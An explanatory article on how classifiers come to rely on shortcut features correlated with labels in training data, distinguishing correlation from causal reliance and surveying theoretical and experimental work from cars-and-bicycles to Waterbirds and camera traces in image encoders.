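# Telling correlations in the training data from the causes of a classifier's outputs

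## What it means for a feature to cause a model's output

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. Suppose an engineer uses machine learning to build one from labelled street photographs, to report whether a picture contains a bicycle. Bicycles and cars appear on the same streets, so most of the pictures with a bicycle also contain a car. When the classifier outputs "bicycle", it may be responding to the bicycle, the car, or both. High accuracy on more photographs of the same streets will not show which, because a car on those streets is decent evidence of a bicycle.

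The example comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, in which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) suppose a correlation of 0.8 between cars and bicycles. If half of the photographs contain a car and half contain a bicycle, then out of every 100 photographs, 45 contain both, 45 contain neither, 5 contain only a car and 5 contain only a bicycle. A classifier that finds every bicycle and ignores cars will then output "bicycle" for 90% of the photographs with a car and 10% of those without one. In the case Goyal and colleagues describe, editing the cars out of the pictures leaves the output virtually unchanged, even though those percentages alone suggest that cars matter a great deal to the classifier. Another classifier trained on the same pictures might rely heavily on the cars and produce much the same percentages.

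A *feature* here is any property of the input that people can name, such as the presence of a car, the colour of an animal's fur or the length of a text. A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its output changes when someone changes that feature and keeps the rest of the input fixed. The classifier that only finds bicycles does not rely on cars, no matter how often cars appear alongside the bicycles it finds.

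### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The bicycle classifier is a *discriminative model*, meaning a model trained to map an input to a label or a score without modelling how inputs arise. (A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, is another.) Training needs a loss function L, which measures how far an output f(x) lies from the correct label y. The quantity to make small is the average loss, or risk, which Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, write as

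R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

where E stands for the average over all the inputs and labels that might come up. Nobody can compute that average, so the training procedure works with the average over the examples it has, and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the error is low.

The formula does not refer to cars or bicycles. Two models with the same outputs on the training photographs get the same score, whichever features they rely on. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly and that developers have only limited control over which of them the procedure finds. So low error on the training photographs shows that the outputs match the labels there, but not what the outputs would be if the photographs were different.

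### Observing a feature and setting it

Computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation uses different notation for finding a car in a photograph and for putting one there. P(output | car) is the distribution of outputs across photographs that already contain a car. P(output | do(car)) is the distribution of outputs after someone has put a car into every photograph, whatever was in it before.

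The second act is an *intervention*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves all other causal processes alone. In the entry's example, the knob and igniter of a gas grill normally control the flame, but a cook could also pour in kerosene and light it with a match. The new flame changes how the meat cooks but not the position of the knob, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

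Pasting a car into every photograph doesn't change which ones contain bicycles, so the classifier that only finds bicycles still outputs "bicycle" for half of them. Removing every car also gives 50%. The observed gap between 90% and 10% therefore came entirely from *confounding*, an association between two things that arises because something else influences both. Here, busy streets bring cars and bicycles together. Bell and Wang give a tidier example, in which the moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness are therefore correlated, but altering the tide would not brighten the sky.

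Changing the car alone assumes that an editor can alter the car without altering anything else. Goyal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it can fail, for instance when two features exclude each other. Changing a scene to night also means that it is no longer daytime.

### The path from the world to the output

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, place the model inside a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. Combined with the diagram that Goyal and colleagues draw for images, it comes to two lines that meet at the output:

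world → features and label → input → output

world → training data → weights → output

On the upper line, the world (streets, traffic, the photographer's habits) determines which features a scene has and what its correct label is. Features may also influence one another. Together the features produce the input, the pixels. On the lower line, an earlier sample of labelled scenes forms the training data, and the training procedure uses these data and the engineer's chosen settings to produce the weights. The input and the weights produce the output.

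Anyone who has the model can compute exactly how its output depends on its input, but the other arrows in the causal diagram are different. For example, nobody has a full account of how a street scene produces a photograph.

Cars in an image can correlate with the output "bicycle" for two reasons. The first is that the car's pixels affect the output, which happens only if the classifier's weights make the output respond to them. The second is that busy streets tend to contain both cars and bicycles, and the bicycle's pixels affect the output. This produces a correlation even if the car's pixels have no effect.

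A correlation in the training data can affect a model's outputs by shaping its weights during training. The finished model applies the same weights to every photograph, so the weights alone cannot explain why one photograph scores higher than another. They do determine whether the car's pixels can affect the score. A correlation in the training data may therefore lead a model to rely on cars, but it does not guarantee that the model will.

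In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish an object's real features from the values fed into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can make them differ, for example by feeding in a picture of a street without cars when the real street had one. On their account, the inputs cause the output, and "cause" refers only to this technical system. A researcher can therefore study what changes the output without first working out what causes what on the street.

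### Four statements that people run together

With the diagram in hand, four claims about a feature come apart:

1. The feature correlates with the label.
2. The feature correlates with the model's output.
3. Changing the feature changes the model's output.
4. The feature causes the label in the world.

As in Bell and Wang, "correlates" here refers to any observed relationship between two variables, linear or not.

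A feature can correlate with the label but not with the output, because the model may be unable to express the relationship. Raskutti and colleagues consider a number x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a label equal to x², so x completely determines the label. If a model that can only fit straight lines is trained on x alone with squared error, negative and positive values of x pull the slope in opposite directions. The best slope is therefore zero, and the best model outputs 1/3 for every input, so its output does not correlate with x.

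A feature can also correlate with the output without affecting it. The car is one example, and a small experiment by Goyal and colleagues is another. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network's outputs followed orientation, so they also correlated with colour. But when the researchers switched a bar's colour and kept its position and width the same, the prediction didn't change. The task was very easy, and the result depended on having enough training data, so the experiment shows that a network's output can be unaffected by a strongly correlated feature but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

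A feature can also affect a model's output without being correlated with it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent, fair coin flips lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Turning over just one of the coins always changes the output. But neither coin on its own is correlated with the output, because the output is 1 half the time whichever way that coin lands.

Finally, a feature can change a classifier's output without causing the true label. Penzel and Denzler trained a network on photographs in which the cats had dark fur and the dogs had light fur. It correctly classified 93.92% of test photographs with the same pattern, but only 45.78% of those with the pattern reversed. When they used an image-editing model to gradually darken a dog's fur, the network's prediction changed from "dog" to "cat". Fur colour affected the output, even though a dog with black fur is still a dog.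 A comparison network, trained on photographs without the imposed pattern, kept predicting "dog" as the fur darkened, though its score for "cat" rose somewhat. A feature can therefore affect a score without changing the predicted label, so causing an output is a matter of degree.

A change that flips a model's prediction may not affect the outcome being predicted, so recommendations based on the model can fail in practice. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) raises this concern about predictive models, such as a model of loan default. An applicant who changes the right entry on a form may get a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

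A model need not rely only on causes of the label. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the example of a home pregnancy test, which is a good test even though it detects hormones that accompany pregnancy rather than what caused it. For judging what a model relies on, the distinction between core and shortcut features is more useful. A *core feature* defines the label or keeps predicting it outside the training data. A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The hormones are a core feature of pregnancy, although they do not cause it.

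Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Heatmaps of one network's activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image. The token's exact position differed slightly between hospitals, so it helped to predict how common the disease was at each one. This makes the position a shortcut feature, but doesn't establish that the network relied on it. Moving the token and recomputing the output would be better evidence of that than a heatmap.

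Many researchers call shortcut features "spurious". The term can be confusing because a spurious correlation in statistics is a non-causal one. The link between tides and moonlight is spurious by that standard, but it is stable enough to use for prediction. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. They call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or does harm.

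### Why "direct cause" needs a list

A trained network is a fixed function, so the same photograph produces the same output every time unless the model deliberately adds randomness. Strictly speaking, the whole input, acting through the weights, causes the output. Someone who says that the car in the photograph caused the output is claiming that the output depends on that one nameable part of the input.

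According to Raskutti and colleagues, a function f does not depend on feature j at all if some other function g, which never receives feature j, gives the same result on every possible input. That is, f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ), where x₋ⱼ is the input without feature j. Requiring f and g to agree only on the photographs that someone happened to collect would be a much weaker condition.

Whether a feature is a *direct* cause also depends on which other features the researcher has chosen to consider. In *Causal Models*, one variable is a direct cause of another if its influence does not pass through any further variable on the list, so that changing it still makes a difference for at least one way of holding the other variables on the list fixed. Suppose the bicycle classifier's score drops at night. If the list contains only "time of day" and "bicycle", time of day is a direct cause of the score. If the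 researcher adds "brightness of the picture" and holds it fixed, the drop may vanish, in which case time of day affects the score only through brightness. Neither list is wrong. If the list includes the pixels themselves, no named feature is a direct cause, because every feature affects the output through the pixels.

The claim that a classifier "directly uses" cars is incomplete without a list of the other features being held fixed. The choice of features can also affect the size of the measured effect, since holding brightness fixed and letting it vary are different experiments.

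### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to research on models. For the bicycle classifier, the three levels are as follows.

- **Association:** do photographs with cars tend to receive the output "bicycle"?
- **Intervention:** does adding or removing cars change how often the output is "bicycle"?
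- **Counterfactual:** this photograph has a car and received the output "bicycle"; would it have received a different output without the car?

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* contains a theorem that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Two toy models from Raskutti and colleagues show why. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every observed example. One model outputs x₂, and the other outputs the average of x₁ and x₂. No number of such examples can distinguish the models, but if x₁ is set to 2 and x₂ to 0, a combination that never occurs in the data, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

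Inferring a counterfactual about one photograph from the average effect of an intervention can also go wrong. Adding a car might raise the score in half of the photographs and lower it by the same amount in the other half. The average effect would be zero, even though the car changed the score of every photograph.

A researcher can run a trained network on the same photograph with and without a car, whereas an epidemiologist cannot give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same time. Joshi and colleagues, writing about the internal workings of language models, nonetheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For photographs, the difficulty is mostly in editing the image. The car hid part of the street, so somebody has to decide what to paint in its place, and the network's output may reflect that choice as well as the car's absence.

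## Why training on labelled examples makes models use correlations

A model can often lower its average error on the training examples by relying on a shortcut feature. In some tasks, the most accurate predictor on the training data uses the shortcut. In others, the core feature would be enough by itself, but trained models still rely on the shortcut.

### When the best predictor uses the shortcut

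Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and half of its training photographs show cows and half show camels. It can read three features. The animal's shape is the core feature and matches the label in 90% of the photographs; in the rest, the animal is too far away or something blocks the view. The ground (grass or sand) matches the label in 80%, because photographers usually find cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The sky (cloudy or clear) also matches it in 80%. These figures are made up. Assume the features are independent given the label, so among photographs of cows, knowing the ground doesn't help predict the sky or how clearly the shape shows.

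Because the features are independent, their odds multiply. A cow-like shape favours "cow" by 9 to 1. Sand and a clear sky each favour "camel" by 4 to 1, or 16 to 1 together. An animal with a cow-like shape, on sand and under a clear sky, is therefore a camel with odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and the best predictor outputs "camel". If the ground favours one animal and the sky favours the other, they cancel out and the prediction depends on the shape alone.

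In 10% of the training photographs, the ground and sky both indicate a different label from the shape. The ground and sky indicate the correct label in 6.4% of all photographs and the shape does in 3.6%, so using the ground and sky instead of the shape in these cases raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not remove this advantage, because it comes from the whole distribution and not from an unlucky sample.

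If the classifier is then used in a place where ground and sky are unrelated to the animal, both will indicate a different label from the shape in 25% of the photographs, and the shape will be right in 90% of those. Accuracy falls to 70%, while a classifier that used only the shape would still score 90%. If the correlations reverse, so that ground and sky each match the label only 20% of the time, accuracy falls to 32.8%.

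If the shape matched the label more than 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time, it would outweigh ground and sky combined. But the ground could still affect the classifier's score. For example, if the only features are the original 90% shape and the ground, a cow-like shape has a 97% probability of being a cow on grass and 69% on sand. The predicted label follows the shape every time, but cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, is lowest when the scores equal these probabilities, so the ideal score also depends on the ground.

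*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a task without images or text. A model was trained to predict which of two optimisation programs would find the lower point of a mathematical function, using numerical summaries of the function's shape. Both programs use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't affect what the programs do, but it changes some of the summaries. The model's R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average) was 0.85 on ordinary test functions and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model given only the summaries that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both.

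Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides, but only in training. Grass and sand fit this definition in the example above, but they would not if shape were always enough to identify the animal, because the background would then add no information.

### When the core feature would have been enough

Models rely on shortcuts even then. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the reason in deliberately easy tasks, where the core features determine the label and the shortcut takes only two values. They studied linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features and use its sign as the label:

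h(x) = w_core · x_core + w_short · x_short + b.

If the labels are +1 and −1, the *margin* of an example is its label times the classifier's score h(x). The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For an example with margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5 but never reaches zero. The weights therefore keep growing after the classifier gets every training example right, and the examples with the smallest margins contribute most of the remaining loss. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, its weights approach the direction of the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares)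 that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

This preference does not always make a classifier use a shortcut. Suppose the core feature is a single number that always equals the label, and the shortcut is another number that usually equals it. The max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, because any weight on it would reduce the margin of the examples where it is wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two properties of training data, which they call skews, that lead classifiers to use the shortcut anyway.

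The *geometric skew* arises because real core features are more complicated than a single number. In the researchers' experiments, separating handwritten digits into two classes took larger weights as the training set grew, possibly because larger sets include more hard cases. A classifier that uses only core features needs weights large enough for the whole training set. If it also uses the shortcut, it can rely on that for the majority of examples, where the shortcut matches the label, and the core weights need only be large enough for the minority where it doesn't. The max-margin classifier uses the shortcut because this takes smaller weights overall.

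Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that

1 − 2√r ≤ w_short ≤ 1/r − 1.

A stronger correlation leaves a smaller minority, which lowers r and makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut. If r is 0.9, the shortcut's weight is at most 0.11. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut in an example with a margin of 1 lowers the margin by at least 1.2 and makes the classifier misclassify the example.

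The *statistical skew* comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, all examples have roughly the same loss, so the first update moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, its weight moves 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as far as the weight of a core feature that always matches. Later updates can correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. In data without a geometric skew, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the ratio at step 1,000 doesn't halve until step 1,000,000.

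To test this skew separately in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They repeated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Repetition adds no new images to separate, so it creates no geometric skew. But networks trained on the repeated data relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

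Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that irrelevant detail in the input can also lead a model to use a shortcut. Each of their examples consists of 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which always equals the label (+1 or −1). Another is the shortcut, which is either +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples, and it got all of them right. On test data where the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than chance.

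The shortcut's values are ten times as large as the core feature's, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut is wrong on about a hundred training examples, but each has its own pattern of noise, so the classifier can correct them one by one with small weights on the noise features. If there are few such examples compared with the number of noise features, fitting the training data with the shortcut and the noise requires smaller weights than fitting it with the core feature. The correction fails on new examples because their noise is different. The classifier was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

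This model had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so its reliance on the shortcut did not come from having more weights than examples, which is an explanation researchers often give. Puli and colleagues also proved that if a linear classifier in this setting gives every training example the same margin, it puts all its weight on the core feature. Loss functions that penalise margins above a target encourage equal margins. They reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, so the loss functions they replaced were partly responsible for that reliance.

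These proofs concern linear classifiers, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a two-layer neural network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, like the two coins in the previous section, and a third input, the shortcut, almost always equals the label. The network learns the shortcut first, partly because it is simpler to extract. It then classifies most examples with a wide margin, so they contribute little to further updates. As a result, the network fails to learn the real rule even with about as much data as it would need without the shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

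The proof holds only if exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of examples contradicts the shortcut, the network eventually learns the rule too, but does not forget the shortcut.

### The dispute over "spurious" words

With cows and camels, most people agree that the core feature is the animal, not the ground. In language, researchers disagree about which correlations a model should use. Of the 287 papers in Bell and Wang's survey, 126 call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise, and only 12 do so because it is not causal.

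Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature (such as the presence of one word) and the label is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader doesn't judge the review by that word alone, because it can also appear in sarcasm or after "not". In what they call a competency problem with two labels, each label has a probability of exactly one half given any single word. They accept that someone who only wants accurate sentiment scores would do well to use "amazing", but they want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

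Human-made datasets rarely meet this condition. Gardner and colleagues model the people who write examples as starting from balanced data and discarding each negative example that contains a given word with probability r. The share of positive examples among those containing the word then becomes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance, but it makes small imbalances detectable. With a threshold of three standard errors, a word that appears 100 times counts as imbalanced if it has the same label at least 65% of the time. For a word that appears 10,000 times, 51.5% is enough.

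Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models respond to such words. The SNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a probability between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly associated words. The gap was 2.2 points for a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. As they acknowledge, a model may treat a lone word differently from the same word in a sentence.

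In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this definition treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. But replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes the sentiment, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't.

He illustrates this with a toy grammar in which each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. If 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of sentences about sushi are negative, the subject predicts the sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment.

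A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose writers negate exactly half of their sentences, whatever sentiment they want to express. "Delicious" then appears equally often in positive sentences and in negative ones such as "the pizza was not delicious". Neither "delicious" nor "not" predicts the sentiment on its own, but deleting "not" from that sentence makes it positive.

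Gardner and colleagues attribute single-word correlations mainly to the biases of the people who create the data. In Eisenstein's grammar, these correlations appear whenever negation is not perfectly balanced. If writers negate 10% of their sentences, 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive, even though no writer is biased in the ordinary sense. A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation alone doesn't make it spurious. Deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that an actor's name doesn't determine whether a review is favourable.

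Eisenstein's edits concern whether the correct label changes, while reliance concerns whether the model's output changes, so a model can be judged by comparing the two. If a model's sentiment score changes when "sushi" replaces "pizza", it is responding to something that doesn't affect the label, but a change when "not" is removed is appropriate because a good reader's judgement would change too.

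Joshi, Pan and He (2022) build on this difference in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They ask how likely the label is to change if a feature is removed (its necessity) and how likely adding the feature is to produce the label (its sufficiency). A director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive review. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient. They argue that relying on a single feature is not always bad, and that a model errs when it ignores the words that "not" combines with. Removing necessary features like "not" from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

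On that view, Gardner and colleagues' single-word test shows that words affect the output, but can't distinguish a model that handles negation properly from one that outputs "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not". *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing the data too little leaves spurious correlations in place, while balancing it too much removes meaningful information. Eisenstein's approach is more useful for studying what a model relies on, because a word's correlation with the label doesn't show whether changing the word should change the output.

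### Camera traces in image encoders

Some correlations involve features that nobody notices, unlike a pasture or a "not", which people can see. An *image encoder* is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other programs use to classify or search for pictures. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the numbers from 47 image encoders contained information about the camera. They masked the central 95% of each photograph, leaving almost nothing of the scene, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's numbers. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. For every encoder trained to match images with captions, the classifier was right more than 20% of the time, and for some more than 30%.

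An encoder may carry this information without it affecting any result, so Ramos and colleagues also tested whether it affected image search. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoder's numbers for one photograph of a pair, the query, to search a collection for the other. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the rest of the collection came from the other type of camera. When it came from the same type as the query, success could fall below 85%, because the query's numbers were sometimes closer to those for a picture of something else from a similar camera than to those for the same scene from a different one. The researchers could not establish why encoders had become sensitive to cameras.

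The follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), points to correlations in the training data. The researchers examined about 40 million captioned web images that still carried their camera settings. Photographers use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land, for example, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an image's category correlates with its JPEG compression settings, though the correlation is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

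To find out whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues changed the correlations and retrained the network. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category, recompressed all the images, and varied the probability that an image received its category's setting instead of a random one. The higher this probability, the more the compression settings interfered with the trained network's recognition of objects. Accuracy fell on the ordinary test images at high probabilities, but rose on test images compressed according to the same scheme, as in the example of the cows and camels.

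When the settings were entirely random, the network's internal numbers contained almost no information about compression. They contained more in a network trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that even the weak natural correlation had an effect. Strengthening the correlation with compression also made the network encode more about resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, so it seems to have become sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general.

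The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images with weaker, natural and stronger correlations between camera settings and topic. Camera settings consistently interfered more with scene matching in encoders trained on the stronger set, and tended to interfere less in those trained on the weaker set. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the camera settings from an encoder's numbers showed no such clear pattern. Randomly blurring and recolouring the training images can reduce encoders' sensitivity to camera settings.

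Camera traces are a shortcut in some tasks but valid evidence in others. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks trained with strong compression correlations were better than the ordinary network at telling AI-generated images from real photographs, a task that depends partly on fine pixel-level traces.

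## Which of several correlated features a model adopts

A photograph of a cat shows its shape, the texture of its fur and the room behind it, and all three may correlate with the label. Networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mostly by texture, whereas people go by shape, so a hairless cat's wrinkled skin may lead a network to classify it as an elephant. The strength of the correlations doesn't fully explain such preferences, because networks sometimes rely on a feature that predicts the label less well than another available feature.

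In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain which feature a model adopts in terms of predictivity and availability. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A background that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small bird in the middle of it, whichever predicts the label better.

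### Separating predictivity from availability

The two properties are hard to vary separately in natural photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. Its sign is the best guess at the label from that feature alone, and a larger μ makes the guess more reliable. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85.

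The model never receives the two hidden numbers themselves. In the simplest version, it receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions of length 1. The factors α_c and α_s are the features' *amplification*. Raising α_s makes the shortcut take up a wider range of the input without making it a better predictor, much as a colour becomes more prominent when it covers more of a picture. The researchers' other way of changing availability is *nesting*, which means passing a feature through the layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The information survives, but the model has to undo more layers to recover it.

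Relying on the shortcut is not always a mistake in these data. In the main experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 among examples with the same label. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the best possible classifier gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature, which raises accuracy from 90% to about 90.7%. Hermann and colleagues therefore define

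shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

To measure reliance, the researchers gave each trained model 900 combinations of z_s and z_c from an even grid, where the two features are uncorrelated. The reliance score is 1 if the outputs follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. The test is an intervention because the researchers set the features themselves.

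The first experiment used an eight-layer network trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network favoured the more available one. When the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature, the network still relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias was 0.53 in the plotted example network. Adding layers increased the bias on the same data.

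The bias also depends on the network's *activation function*, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The common ReLU function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without such a function, a network of any depth can only compute a weighted sum of the original inputs. These linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias. When amplification was equal, networks were biased towards the feature with less nesting.

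An amplification ratio of 64 is extreme, but a much smaller ratio was enough to bias an image classifier. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image. The shortcut's value set the circle's colour, and the core feature's value set the square's. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, was biased towards the circle when the circle's relative availability, which they controlled through its size, was 4. The bias appeared even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

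They found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background match the label more often, the network's accuracy fell sharply on images where the bird and background did not match, much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. None of these edits changed how often the type of background matched the bird, so how well each feature predicted the training labels cannot explain the difference.

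### What the kernel theory explains

Hermann and colleagues used the *neural tangent kernel* to explain why linear networks behave differently. For two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. It stays nearly constant while a very wide network trains, which makes the training much easier to analyse. The kernel decomposes into patterns called *eigenfunctions*, each with a number called its *eigenvalue*. With squared error, the part of the error that follows a given pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

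In Hermann and colleagues' analysis, the kernel of a two-layer linear network has only one pattern with an eigenvalue above zero. Amplifying a feature makes the network's use of that pattern larger or smaller but can't change its shape, so neither feature gains an advantage. The kernel of a ReLU network has two such patterns, and amplification changes how the network mixes them. The network is then more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

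α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the model would therefore favor the shortcut if it were amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the core feature. The result gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size, because the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that examples with the same label lie very close together.

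Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of closeness and find that even linear networks can favour shortcuts. They treat the training data as a set of clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A strong shortcut produces a few large clusters where it matches the label and small ones where it doesn't. Patterns that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

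The large clusters can also keep more influence after training. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, and examples vary around the centres with variance σ² in every direction, training with squared error gives that cluster's direction a weight of size

w = π / (σ² + π).

With σ² = 1, a cluster containing 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31, and one containing 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. The large cluster's advantage almost disappears when examples lie close together, as Hermann and colleagues assumed.

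The two results are compatible. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to the training distribution, and Hermann and colleagues compare each network with an optimal classifier that is also linear. A linear network that found the best fit would therefore have little or no shortcut bias by this comparison, even if it relied heavily on the shortcut.

Lim and colleagues also qualify Puli and colleagues' account, in which the preference for large margins drives reliance on shortcuts. If the loss function penalises large outputs strongly enough, the relative weights approach those from training with squared error, and these still favour the larger clusters, so the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause.

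For real photographs, Lim and colleagues measure availability by how closely a way of labelling the images aligns with the kernel's leading patterns. In Waterbirds, the network's predictions mostly followed a labelling in which a bird counts as a waterbird only if it is on water. This labelling had higher availability than the true labels, but the researchers chose it after looking at the predictions, which weakens the evidence.

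The measure also failed in a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The predictions of a network trained from scratch were close to the background type, even though the background had lower availability than the true label. Most of the training images showed landbirds, and the network had first learned to output "landbird" for everything. The true label is closer to that constant answer than the background is, which raised the label's availability score.

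### Learning a feature first and relying on it later

A feature that a network learns first does not always have the most influence at the end. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the early part of training alone. The network learns the shortcut faster if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. A shortcut that matches 90% of the time must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to come first. One that matches 60% of the time must be more than five times as strong.

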